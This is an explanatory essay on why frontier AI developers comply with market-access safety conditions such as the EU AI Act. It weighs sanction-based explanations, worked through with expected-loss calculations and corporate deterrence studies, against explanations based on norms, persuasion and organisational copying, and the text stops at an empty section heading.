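# Why frontier AI developers comply with safety conditions attached to market access

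## Market-access conditions and the two explanations of compliance

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets safety conditions for companies that sell AI in the EU. Some of these conditions cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT. If such a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and the company must document the tests, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the text. It must also assess and mitigate the risks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties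 to notify the Commission of the model, report incidents and protect against cyberattack. The risks include cyberattacks, incidents involving biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological materials, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and the loss of human control over AI, according to the Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

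A company that neglects these duties risks a fine. It also risks losing the European market, because the Commission can demand that it withdraw the model. The risk of losing the market makes the duties a market-access condition, which is something a developer must do to start or keep selling in a market, or to sell to a particular government. A fine alone would not make them one, since a company that can afford the fine can keep selling.

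Companies may meet such conditions because they fear sanctions and the loss of the market, or because they have come to regard the required conduct as right, and it is not obvious which. The question matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Act draws a similar line based on the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can add models trained with less computation if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal class only roughly matches the frontier, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, while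 the most capable models continue to advance. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

### Five instruments

Governments have at least five instruments for attaching conditions to a sale, and these differ in what the government can withhold.

1. Permission before release: the product stays off the market until an authority lets it on. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for public services that could sway opinion.
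2. Continuing duties backed by withdrawal: the developer may sell without asking, but an authority can take the product off the market later. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models work this way.
3. An emergency block: an authority stops the product at once, before it has finished establishing a breach, as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.
4. An export licence: the developer's home government withholds leave to supply foreigners. The nearest case for a released model is the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 suspending foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was a directive and not a licence.
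5. Terms of government purchase: the state withholds only its own custom. A US executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so the terms need not concern safety at all.

If a developer needs permission to sell a product, the product stays off the market until the authority approves it. If the developer may sell until someone stops it, the condition has force only if the developer expects the authority to act.

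The order to Anthropic is also a poor example of a market-access condition. It lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore could not learn from the order itself what Anthropic had to do to regain its customers, or whether it had to do anything.

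### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the EU powers ranging from requesting information to blocking market access. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The lightest power is to request information. *Article 91* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission ask a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq reported that the Commission's AI Office first sent such requests in late August 2026.

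If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the Office. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and may request access to the model, including its source code. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* clarified that the Commission may ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

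Under Article 92, a developer can put a new model on sale before EU regulators have evaluated it, although Stan's article presents the provision as a power to evaluate models before release. The Act therefore belongs with the conditions that impose continuing duties rather than those that require permission before release.

Next come measures. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request that a provider do any of the following:

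- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models at large;
- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the Union;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Read literally, the text requires a prior evaluation only for mitigation. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can avoid a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

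Under Article 101 in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act's relevant provisions, failed to answer an information request or answered it misleadingly, failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For frontier developers, the percentage sets the maximum, because €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

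The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act more quickly by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings for a fine. These measures require urgency, a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one based on first appearances.

The Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until its powers under the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The implementing regulation, with its interim measures, entered into force on 10 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's account of the year without fines, reports that most of the relevant providers had signed and were implementing the Code of Practice, the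 EU's voluntary code by which providers can show that they meet the Act. It also describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with the formal powers in reserve. Compliance during that year does not prove that companies comply willingly, because every company knew when the fines would start. Building a testing programme takes time, so a company that cared only about the fines would have had good reason to begin early.

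### How a developer can respond

A developer fully complies with the duty to test when it runs the tests and uses the results to decide what to release. It may do this only for the European market, or it may practice non-differentiation, which means selling one version everywhere, built to the strictest market's rules.

Symbolic compliance can look the same on paper. The developer adopts the required documents or offices without changing the conduct they are meant to govern. Sociologists call this decoupling. A company might publish a safety framework (its policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require) and then release the model on the planned date regardless of the test results. An authority that reads only the documents would count the company as compliant.

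A developer can also challenge the condition in court, lobby against it, or publicly dispute what the law requires. Declining to sign the Code of Practice may be a form of protest, but it is not in itself a breach, because the Code is voluntary and a company may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

A developer can also hold a product back until it can meet the condition or until the condition is relaxed. Waiting for a condition to be relaxed can be reasonable. In 2026, for example, EU legislators amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, a separate class that includes AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Finally, a developer can leave the market or never enter it.

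A developer can combine these responses, complying fully with one condition and only on paper with another while its lawyers contest a third. Calling a developer compliant overall therefore makes little sense, and it is more useful to assess its conduct under each condition separately.

### Acting on consequences and acting on what is appropriate

Political scientists developed the two explanations by studying a much larger market-access condition. The central and eastern European countries that joined the EU from 2004 had to adopt its rules before joining. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) reviews a decade of research into why these countries adopted the rules. It starts from James March and Johan Olsen's 1989 distinction between two ways of reaching a decision, the logic of consequences and the logic of appropriateness.

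On the external-incentives explanation, developers comply because of sanctions and rewards. They follow the logic of consequences, in which an actor estimates what each option will bring and chooses the one that serves it best. A candidate government accepted the EU's conditions if it valued membership more than what it had to give up to meet them. A frontier developer would likewise weigh its European revenue against the cost of testing, safeguards and delayed releases. The rewards need not come from a state. A developer that tests its models because large customers insist on it also acts on consequences, but its testing is then due to the customers rather than the law.

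According to the norms explanation, developers comply because they have come to regard the required conduct as right or as part of what they are. They follow a logic of appropriateness, doing what they think an actor in their position ought to do in that situation. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's version for states is social learning, in which persuasion and contact with others change what an organisation regards as appropriate. If this goes far enough, the result is an internalised norm, a rule the organisation follows even when no one rewards compliance or punishes a breach. For example, a manager who holds back a model because "we don't ship with that test failed" is not weighing fines at that moment, even if the company first wrote the rule for fear of them.

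The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, so observing it does not show which one is correct. This is called observational equivalence. For example, both predict that a developer will hand over its test results on time under a law backed by fines.

If incentives explain compliance, it should decline when enforcement weakens, whereas if norms explain it, it should mostly persist. EU enlargement offers a rough test, because the EU could no longer use its strongest threat, refusing membership, once a country had joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to decline, but for single-market law it did not. From 2008 to 2015, most new members received fewer formal infringement warnings from the Commission than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. Some scholars suspected that these figures hid poor application in practice, but studies of how states applied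 EU directives did not find the new members generally worse. This looks like evidence against the incentives explanation, but the Commission could still take a state to court over single-market law and seek financial penalties. Sanctions for breaches of democratic norms required all the other member states to agree that a breach had occurred, so the threat was hardly credible, and some governments did backslide on democracy. The record is mixed, but on the whole it seems to fit the incentives explanation better than the single-market figures alone would suggest.

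It is uncertain how much of the evidence from EU accession applies to AI companies. A country could hardly lose its membership once it had joined, whereas a developer needs continued access to the European market and can lose it in any year. Governments also answered to voters and coalition partners, while developers answer to investors, customers and staff. And with only a handful of frontier developers, researchers can't make the kind of comparison they could make across a dozen new member states and many policy areas.

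Regulators also cannot see much of what safety conditions govern. They see the report on a dangerous-capability test but seldom the test itself, and they may never learn how a company uses a model internally before release. A developer that complies for fear of sanctions has reason to do the visible things well and put less effort into the rest. One that has internalised the norm should behave much the same whether or not anyone can check. The AI Office's deep access to models and its reporting channel for whistleblowers make sense mainly if developers comply for fear of sanctions.

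A developer can suddenly stand to lose much more by complying when a rival is about to release a better model and a failed test would mean months of delay. The largest fine that Article 101 allows for a frontier developer is 3% of a year's turnover, or about eleven days of sales. A developer that acts on consequences alone might pay that to stay in the race, and only a threat of withdrawal that it believed the Commission would carry out would give it much reason to wait. A developer that thinks the safeguard is right should keep complying for longer, though it too would probably stop if it stood to lose enough.

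## How sanctions and the loss of a market produce compliance

A developer that weighs a fine against months of delay is making a calculation that economists first worked out for crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article from 1968, assumed that a person breaks the law if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to that person, weighted by its probability:

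expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the person values a given amount of money. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. He argued that offenders have much the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

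Becker's model allows for the influence of norms. Becker lists a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the factors that determine how often they offend, and he expects a rise in "law-abidingness", perhaps through education, to reduce offences. The external-incentives explanation makes a stronger claim than Becker's model because it gives law-abidingness little weight.

### The calculation for a firm

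For a firm that already sells in a market, the punishment may be a fine, exclusion from the market, or both. If the firm cares only about average outcomes and is indifferent to risk, breaching a condition costs it on average:

expected loss = (probability of a fine × the fine) + (probability of exclusion × the profit lost through exclusion)

A firm complies if compliance costs less than both the loss it expects from breaking the rule and the profit it makes in the market. If compliance costs more than that profit, the firm does better to leave or, where the expected loss is small, to stay and break the rule.

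Suppose a firm has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion (all figures here are invented). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, and the firm thinks it has a 10% chance of paying it if it ignores the condition, so the expected loss from the fine is $120 million. The firm also sees a 5% chance of a three-month exclusion that would cost it $1 billion in profit, which adds $50 million. Compliance costs $100 million, less than the total expected loss of $170 million, so the firm complies.

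If both probabilities halve, the expected loss falls to $85 million and the firm stops complying, even though the law and the maximum fine have not changed. The firm stops complying once both probabilities fall below about 59% of their original values.

Each probability depends on whether an authority notices a breach, proves it and decides to punish it. If the authority notices half of all breaches and fines one in five of those it notices, the firm faces a 10% chance of a fine. If the authority then loses staff and notices only a quarter of breaches, that chance falls to 5% without any announced change of policy.

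The table shows how other changes affect the choice, assuming the firm initially earns $4 billion a year in the market, or $1 billion every three months.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from a breach | Cost of compliance | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $170m | $100m | Comply |
| Both probabilities halve | $85m | $100m | Breach |
| The firm expects a third of the maximum fine | $90m | $100m | Breach |
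| The market is twice as large | $220m | $100m | Comply |
| The market is a hundredth of the size | $120.5m | $100m | Leave |
| Compliance delays a release, costing $300m in sales | $170m | $400m | Breach |

In a small market, the expected loss hardly falls, because a fine like the AI Act's depends on worldwide turnover, not local sales. But the firm now earns only $40 million a year there, less than either compliance or the expected loss would cost it. A heavy fine in a small market may therefore drive firms out without making them any safer.

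Delay has the largest effect. With $300 million of lost sales added to the cost of compliance, the firm would comply only if the probability of exclusion rose from 5% to more than 28%, or the probability of the fine rose from 10% to more than 29%. Safety conditions that can delay a release therefore need much stronger enforcement than those that only require paperwork.

The example also shows why a firm might choose symbolic compliance. Suppose the authority mostly reads documents, and the firm can spend $10 million on documents that halve both probabilities. Its expected loss falls to $85 million, which brings its total expected cost to $95 million, compared with $100 million for full compliance and $170 million for open breach. A better-equipped authority could change the firm's choice by testing the model itself, since documents would then give less protection.

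A firm's attitude to risk may affect how strongly a fine deters it. If a government doubles a fine and halves its probability, the expected loss stays the same, but the change will deter a firm that dislikes risk more and a firm that likes risk less. Becker noted a widespread belief, especially among people with judicial experience, that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the size of the punishment does. In his model, this holds only if offenders on balance like risk.

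Raising a penalty is usually cheaper for a government than raising the chance of imposing it, because it needs no extra investigators. But Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A regulator might likewise hesitate to take a widely used AI model off the market. If so, the power to withdraw the model would add little to the developer's expected loss, even if an actual withdrawal would cause a very large one.

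### What makes a condition effective

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier applied similar reasoning to countries that wanted to join the EU. In their external incentives model, the EU usually just withholds the reward if a government doesn't meet the conditions, and the side that needs the agreement less has more bargaining power. They identify four factors that make such conditions more likely to work, and each has a counterpart for a firm.

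The first factor is the reward for complying. Money and power work better than praise, large rewards better than small ones, and near ones better than distant ones. For a developer, the reward is the profit from selling in the market. If it needs permission before release, it loses sales every week it waits. A developer that is already selling gains nothing new by complying and only avoids losing what it has. Under the AI Act, established developers are therefore more like EU member states than candidates for membership, though they have more to lose than member states do.

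Compliance also depends on how clear the conditions are. Governments that don't know what the EU wants tend to procrastinate, do too little or take the wrong measures. The EU can help by specifying its conditions, giving regular feedback and signalling which conditions it will insist on. A developer can easily tell whether it has reported an incident by a deadline, but it is much harder to tell whether it has tested a model well enough when testing methods are changing. The Code of Practice and the Commission's compliance dialogues may therefore improve compliance even if they don't increase the penalties.

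The EU's conditions are credible if a government believes that the EU will withhold the reward if the government fails to meet them and grant it if the government succeeds. The threat to withhold the reward is more credible when the EU would lose little by doing so and the government has no good alternative. But the same bargaining power makes the promise to grant it less credible, because the EU could more easily do without the agreement. Both the threat and the promise are more credible when EU institutions and member states agree on the conditions and apply them consistently, and when no other power offers a similar reward on easier conditions.

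A threat to withdraw an AI model from the EU market should be less credible if European companies and public bodies depend on the model or if the EU's trading partners would retaliate, and more credible if rival developers could quickly replace it. The promise of market access also matters, because a developer has little reason to spend money on meeting a condition if it expects the authority to change the condition later or block the product anyway.

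Lastly, governments resist conditions that could drive them from office or that harm groups able to block them, and some lack the money or expertise to comply. In a company, compliance can delay releases and make products worse, and managers whose sales suffer may oppose it. A company may also lack people who can run the tests. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier added that some governments welcomed EU conditions because they could use them to push through reforms they already wanted. A safety team could likewise use a legal duty to win an argument against its own sales department. The law would then be necessary for the change, even though some of the people who made the change believed in it for other reasons.

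Their original research on central and eastern Europe strongly supported the model. Before the EU offered membership, countries adopted its rules only selectively. After it did, its conditions became the main reason countries adopted them. A credible promise of membership and a credible threat of exclusion mattered most. Clarity helped explain compliance with policy rules, while domestic costs mattered mainly for political conditions such as democracy. Social learning mattered mostly where the EU had attached no such conditions.

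In 2017 they reassessed the model, using their own and others' studies, and again found that credibility was the crucial condition. Candidates in the western Balkans and Turkey faced much the same reward and threat of exclusion as earlier candidates, but had less reason to believe the promise of membership, and the EU's conditions had less effect. The new members' good record of complying with single-market law was harder to account for. It is reasonable to credit the sanctions that remained after accession, but that explanation was made after the fact, and officials may simply have got used to the rules.

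The model also has a narrower purpose than its name suggests. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier say they designed it to explain how likely the EU is to correct compliance problems through sanctions, not whether those problems arise in the first place. For AI companies, it should therefore best explain how a developer responds after a regulator objects. It is less useful for explaining why one developer had good safeguards before anyone asked for them.

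### Why a firm may follow one market's rules everywhere

A developer may follow European rules in countries without such rules because selling the same compliant product there is more profitable than making a second version. Its compliance therefore doesn't necessarily show that it believes in the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this influence of EU rules outside the EU the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call it the de facto effect, to distinguish it from the de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU rules into their own law.

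The company first decides whether the European market is worth the cost of complying, as in the calculation above. If it is, the company compares the cost of applying the same rules elsewhere with the cost of maintaining a separate version. Suppose, again with invented figures, that applying the European safeguards in the rest of the world would cost $20 million a year in lost sales and extra computing, while a second version would cost $60 million a year to build and maintain. Selling one version everywhere would save the company $40 million a year, which gives it a reason to do so even if no regulator outside Europe has threatened it and nobody in the company thinks the safeguards are a good idea.

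Siegmann and Anderljung name several factors that make this more likely:

- The strict market is large, and companies that also sell elsewhere serve much of it.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other markets in at least some respects, since otherwise they would change nothing abroad.
- The regulator has enough expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat dearer or worse.
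- Separate versions are expensive, particularly if the developer has to split them early in development and then maintain two sets of technology.

Customers may also take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. That gives the company a further reason to comply abroad, but their trust is still an external reward.

These factors affect different kinds of safety work differently. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities once and use the results in every country, so restricting the test to the European version would save almost nothing. The same goes for protecting the model's weights against theft, since a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere. A filter that makes a chatbot refuse certain requests, by contrast, may cost little to turn off in individual countries. Release dates are even easier to vary, since a company can sell the same model everywhere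 but release it in Europe months later. The external-incentives explanation therefore predicts that developers will comply worldwide with some duties in a law and only locally with others in the same law.

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast a de facto effect for parts of it. They thought it particularly likely for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for products such as medical devices. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and some government uses, where markets tend to be more regional. The Commission's draft did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers might still want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. Because this was a forecast, based on market structure and precedents such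 as the EU's data-protection law, it can't show that the effect occurred.

A de facto effect can also lead to new laws. Once large companies meet European rules, another government can adopt similar ones without adding much to those companies' costs. Companies that have already paid for compliance may support such a law because it makes their competitors pay as well. Their support would be another case of apparent commitment with a commercial motive.

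*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to extend this pressure to governments. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed minimum standards. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries inputs such as specialised chips. A developer whose government had weak rules would then risk losing many markets at once, which would give it a reason to lobby for stricter rules. Like the EU's promises and threats, the plan depends on credibility, because states would have to refuse useful products from major trading partners. They would also need a way to tell whether a product had involved AI from uncertified countries.

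### What studies of companies have found

One of the most direct tests of whether companies weigh expected penalties against the gains from breaking rules found little support for the idea, although companies seem more likely than most offenders to do this because they employ people to make such calculations. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1990, after inspectors had visited. The federal government had introduced 31 standards of care in 1987, following scandals over neglect in nursing homes.

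Braithwaite and Makkai asked each manager how likely the authorities were to discover a persistent breach of six standards, how likely various sanctions were to follow, and how severe each would be for the home. The sanctions included a fine of $2,000, the loss of all federal funding and the loss of the licence to operate, which amounts to exclusion from the market. They multiplied the answers for each sanction and added up the results to get a version of the expected loss in the example above. They then compared this figure with inspectors' and managers' ratings of how well the homes met the standards.

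Expected loss predicted neither. The typical manager rated losing the licence as eight times as severe as losing federal funding for new residents, but managers who rated it as more severe or more likely did not run more compliant homes. The only component with the predicted effect was the perceived chance that the state government, rather than the federal one, would detect a breach. Its correlation with the inspectors' ratings was only 0.10 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers put all the sanctions into one model.

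Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for cases where the theory held. They looked separately at profit-making homes, managers who owned the homes they ran, managers who said they thought about sanctions, and standards that were cheap or expensive to meet. They also checked whether sanctions mattered more to managers who believed less in the standards. Expected loss did not predict compliance well in any of these tests. Belief in the standards had a modest effect on inspectors' ratings of compliance, but not on managers' own ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, tested the theory again with panel data, which follow the same homes over time, and expected utility still did not generally explain compliance.

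The theory had a fairly good chance of holding in this setting. The homes were small, averaging about forty employees, and most managers said they had the final say on important decisions. But nearly all the managers in the study expected strict enforcement. On average they put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance that a total loss of funding would follow at 42%, which the researchers thought unrealistically high. Comparing such managers might reveal little about what would happen if sanctions disappeared. Some managers also said they were only guessing, and the data on the cost of compliance were crude.

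It is hard to say how far this applies to frontier developers. A developer has lawyers who can estimate the chance of a fine, whereas some nursing-home managers told the researchers that they had never thought much about sanctions. But one person runs nearly everything in a nursing home. Braithwaite and Makkai point out that in a large company, top managers may not know when middle managers decide to break a rule. A developer's executives could therefore fear a fine and still fail to get a test done properly.

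The wider literature gives sanctions only a little more support. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible quantitative studies of whether laws, punishments and regulatory activity reduce corporate offending. It grouped the usable results by type of intervention, by whether the study concerned individuals, companies or regions, and by whether the study followed them over time. Of the 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only 4 were statistically significant. Many of the averages came from fewer than ten studies.

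Punishment alone, such as fines and prosecutions, had no consistent effect on companies or individuals. Results for inspections, regulators' budgets and other routine regulatory activity conflicted. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large and significant deterrent effect on average, while eighteen correlational studies showed a slight effect in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The review's summary nevertheless describes the company-level effects of regulatory policy as non-significant.

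Combinations of interventions did better. Six company-level studies of combinations gave a significant average correlation of about 0.11, so the interventions accounted for only around 1% of the variation in offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by members of the same team, covered 80 effects from 58 studies and also found a consistent deterrent effect only for combinations. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Act, which combines information requests, evaluations, fines and withdrawal. But Simpson and colleagues also found that less rigorous and older studies tended to report stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

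These findings count against a simple version of the external-incentives explanation, in which managers compare expected penalties with costs and act on the result. But they don't show that companies would behave the same without penalties, because almost all the studies concern firms that were already subject to the law. The studies also mostly cover ordinary violations by large numbers of firms, so they provide little evidence about a case in which a regulator threatens one of a handful of developers with the loss of a market worth billions. The calculation may well matter more in that case.

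### What the external-incentives explanation predicts

If developers comply mainly because of sanctions and rewards, one should see the following:

- Developers do more after a regulator fines or excludes one of them, because the others revise their estimates of the risk. They do less when a regulator loses staff or when politicians signal that it won't use its powers.
- They put most effort into duties that are clear and that the authority can check.
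- Developers with large sales in a market accept more expensive conditions there. Those with small sales leave or never enter, particularly if fines depend on worldwide turnover.
- When a rival is about to release a better model, developers first give up the safeguards that delay their own releases. They keep the cheap ones.
- They follow the strictest market's rules worldwide where a second version would cost more than it saved, and they split the product once splitting becomes cheap.
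- When a government abolishes a condition, developers stop doing what still costs them more than it brings in. This may take time, because a testing team costs less to keep than it did to build, and customers may have come to expect the results.

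## How norms and social learning produce compliance

If a developer keeps testing its AI models after a government abolishes the duty to do so, people in the company may have come to think that testing is right. Political scientists call the process that could produce this belief "socialisation". *Socialization and Organized Political Violence* (Checkel, 2013) uses a 1969 definition, in which socialisation means bringing actors into a community's norms and rules until they internalise them. This takes time, though researchers disagree about how much, and it probably works less well on adults with settled views than on children.

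A company has no beliefs apart from those of its staff, so a norm produces lasting compliance only if particular employees accept it and the company keeps following it after they leave. It will keep doing so if managers build the norm into hiring, promotion and release procedures.

### From contact to belief

People in the company must first meet others who hold the norm. Laboratory experiments suggested that the amount of contact alone makes people identify with a group, but Checkel reports that studies outside the laboratory found little support for this. Many studies also failed to allow for self-selection. Soldiers who seemed to have learned military values in the army, for example, often held those values before they enlisted. Similarly, a researcher who joins an AI company because she worries about dangerous models did not learn that worry from the company or a regulator.

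Contact may lead to argumentative persuasion, which Checkel (2001) describes in *Why Comply?* as an attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through argument when that person has some freedom to refuse. It differs from simple learning, in which people use new information to pursue the same goals more effectively. If government testers show a developer that users can easily bypass a safeguard, and the developer repairs it to keep its customers, that is simple learning. If the testers convince the developer's managers that they owe the public such tests even when no customer cares, persuasion has changed the managers' goals.

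Checkel expects persuasion to work better under five conditions:

1. The people to be persuaded face a new and uncertain situation, perhaps after a crisis or a serious failure, and so have reason to think about new information.
2. They have few ingrained beliefs that conflict with the message.
3. The persuader has authority in a group to which they belong or want to belong.
4. The persuader argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands.
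5. The discussion takes place in private, away from political pressure.

He drew these conditions from social psychology and calls them preliminary. To see whether they were plausible, he studied how Germany and Ukraine responded in the 1990s to Council of Europe norms on citizenship and minority rights. He interviewed 85 people involved in policy debates, some of them twice, and asked those who had taken part in small meetings to rank how well coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion described what had happened there. He checked their answers against publications and confidential documents.

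Protest and political calculation explained compliance better than persuasion did in Germany, where a 1913 statute still based citizenship on descent. Persuasion explained more in Ukraine, a new state with many inexperienced officials. But Checkel chose the two countries because they differed in history and institutions, and two cases can't show which of the five conditions mattered.

Frontier developers meet some of the conditions under which persuasion works. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is new, and nobody is sure how to do it well. A government scientist who used to work at an AI company may have more authority with its engineers than a Commission lawyer would. But many people in these companies already believe strongly in releasing products quickly, which makes them harder to persuade. Persuasion works best in private meetings, which also suit lobbying, and outsiders can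 rarely tell which took place.

People may also comply because they have adopted a role. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel 2005) distinguishes role playing from strategic calculation and from normative suasion, Checkel's later term for being persuaded that a norm is right. Someone playing a role does what others expect of a person in that position, without calculating the consequences each time or necessarily agreeing. A release manager may refuse to approve a model until the test report arrives because that is what release managers do, even if she privately thinks the tests are useless. If the company removes this duty from her job description, she will probably stop asking for the report, whereas a manager who believes in the tests would object to the change.

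Officials seem to learn to act as their role requires more often than they come to share the beliefs behind it. *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (Checkel, 2004) reports few signs of officials in EU institutions "going native", that is, replacing a national outlook with a European one. Those officials worked together far more closely than AI developers work with regulators, so a few technical meetings are unlikely to change what a developer's managers value.

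### Legitimacy, identification and fit

In the social learning model of EU influence, as Schimmelfennig (2012) explains in *Europeanization beyond Europe*, outsiders adopt EU rules if they consider the rules legitimate, accept the EU's authority and identify with Europe. It also helps if the rules fit their existing traditions and practices, and if the two sides meet often and deliberate. The EU can try to persuade firms and interest groups as well as governments.

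A developer is more likely to see a testing duty as legitimate if its staff think the danger is real, the regulator understands the technology and the same duty binds their rivals. It is harder to get a developer to identify with the EU, because a Californian company does not want to become European in the way that a country applying for membership usually does. Its researchers may care more about what other AI scientists think of them, which would give scientific advisers more influence than officials. Duties also differ in how well they fit a developer's existing practices and norms. Adversarial testing resembles the security checks that software engineers already do, but giving a regulator access to a model's weights conflicts with what companies teach their staff about secrecy.

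Persuasion has a weak record when it isn't backed by large rewards. Schimmelfennig's review covers countries with no near prospect of EU membership and concludes that the EU's influence there was generally inconsistent and slight. Judith Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) used case studies and statistics to compare persuasion with conditions attached to membership. Persuasion alone rarely changed what governments did, and when it did, the effect was moderate and domestic opposition was usually low. Membership conditions worked surprisingly well even against strong opposition.

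Incentives alone also fail fairly often. Checkel's *Compliance and Conditionality* cites a study in which conditions attached to international aid led to compliance only 60% of the time. Governments learned that lenders might pay anyway, and reforms that seemed to come from abroad had little political support at home. In the 1990s, NATO combined incentives with social learning. It set conditions for membership, such as civilian control of the military, and invited officers from applicant countries to attend seminars, join in planning and work in shared offices. Fieldwork suggested that some values spread this way in the Czech Republic and Hungary. The European Commission's mix of compliance dialogues and formal powers is somewhat similar, although the companies taking part are not seeking membership.

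### Copying other organisations

Companies can also come to follow the same practices by copying each other, without anyone persuading anyone. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, and described three processes:

- **Coercive:** a government or another organisation on which they depend presses them to conform.
- **Mimetic:** they copy organisations that seem successful, because they don't know what works.
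- **Normative:** their staff belong to the same professions and bring the same training and standards with them.

Copying among companies should be more common when the technology is uncertain and goals are unclear. Both conditions hold in AI safety, where a company that doesn't know which capabilities to test for can start from a rival's safety framework. Researchers also take their methods with them when they move between developers.

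People and companies can copy a practice without believing in it. Powell used to see colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in sober business clothes, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. Their interview clothes were no evidence of their taste. Similarly, a company that copied its safety framework from the market leader may weaken it as soon as the leader does. The company may also never have followed the framework, in which case its compliance would be symbolic.

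Professional norms can produce more committed compliance, because engineers may sincerely believe in the standards they learned. But individual engineers hold that belief, so the company can lose it when they leave.

Motives may also differ between early and late adopters. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* divides the development of a norm into emergence, a "cascade" in which many actors adopt it, and internalisation, and argues that different motives drive each stage. The first developer to publish a safety framework may have done so because it believed in the framework, and the tenth because a company without one looked careless.

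### Studies of mixed motives

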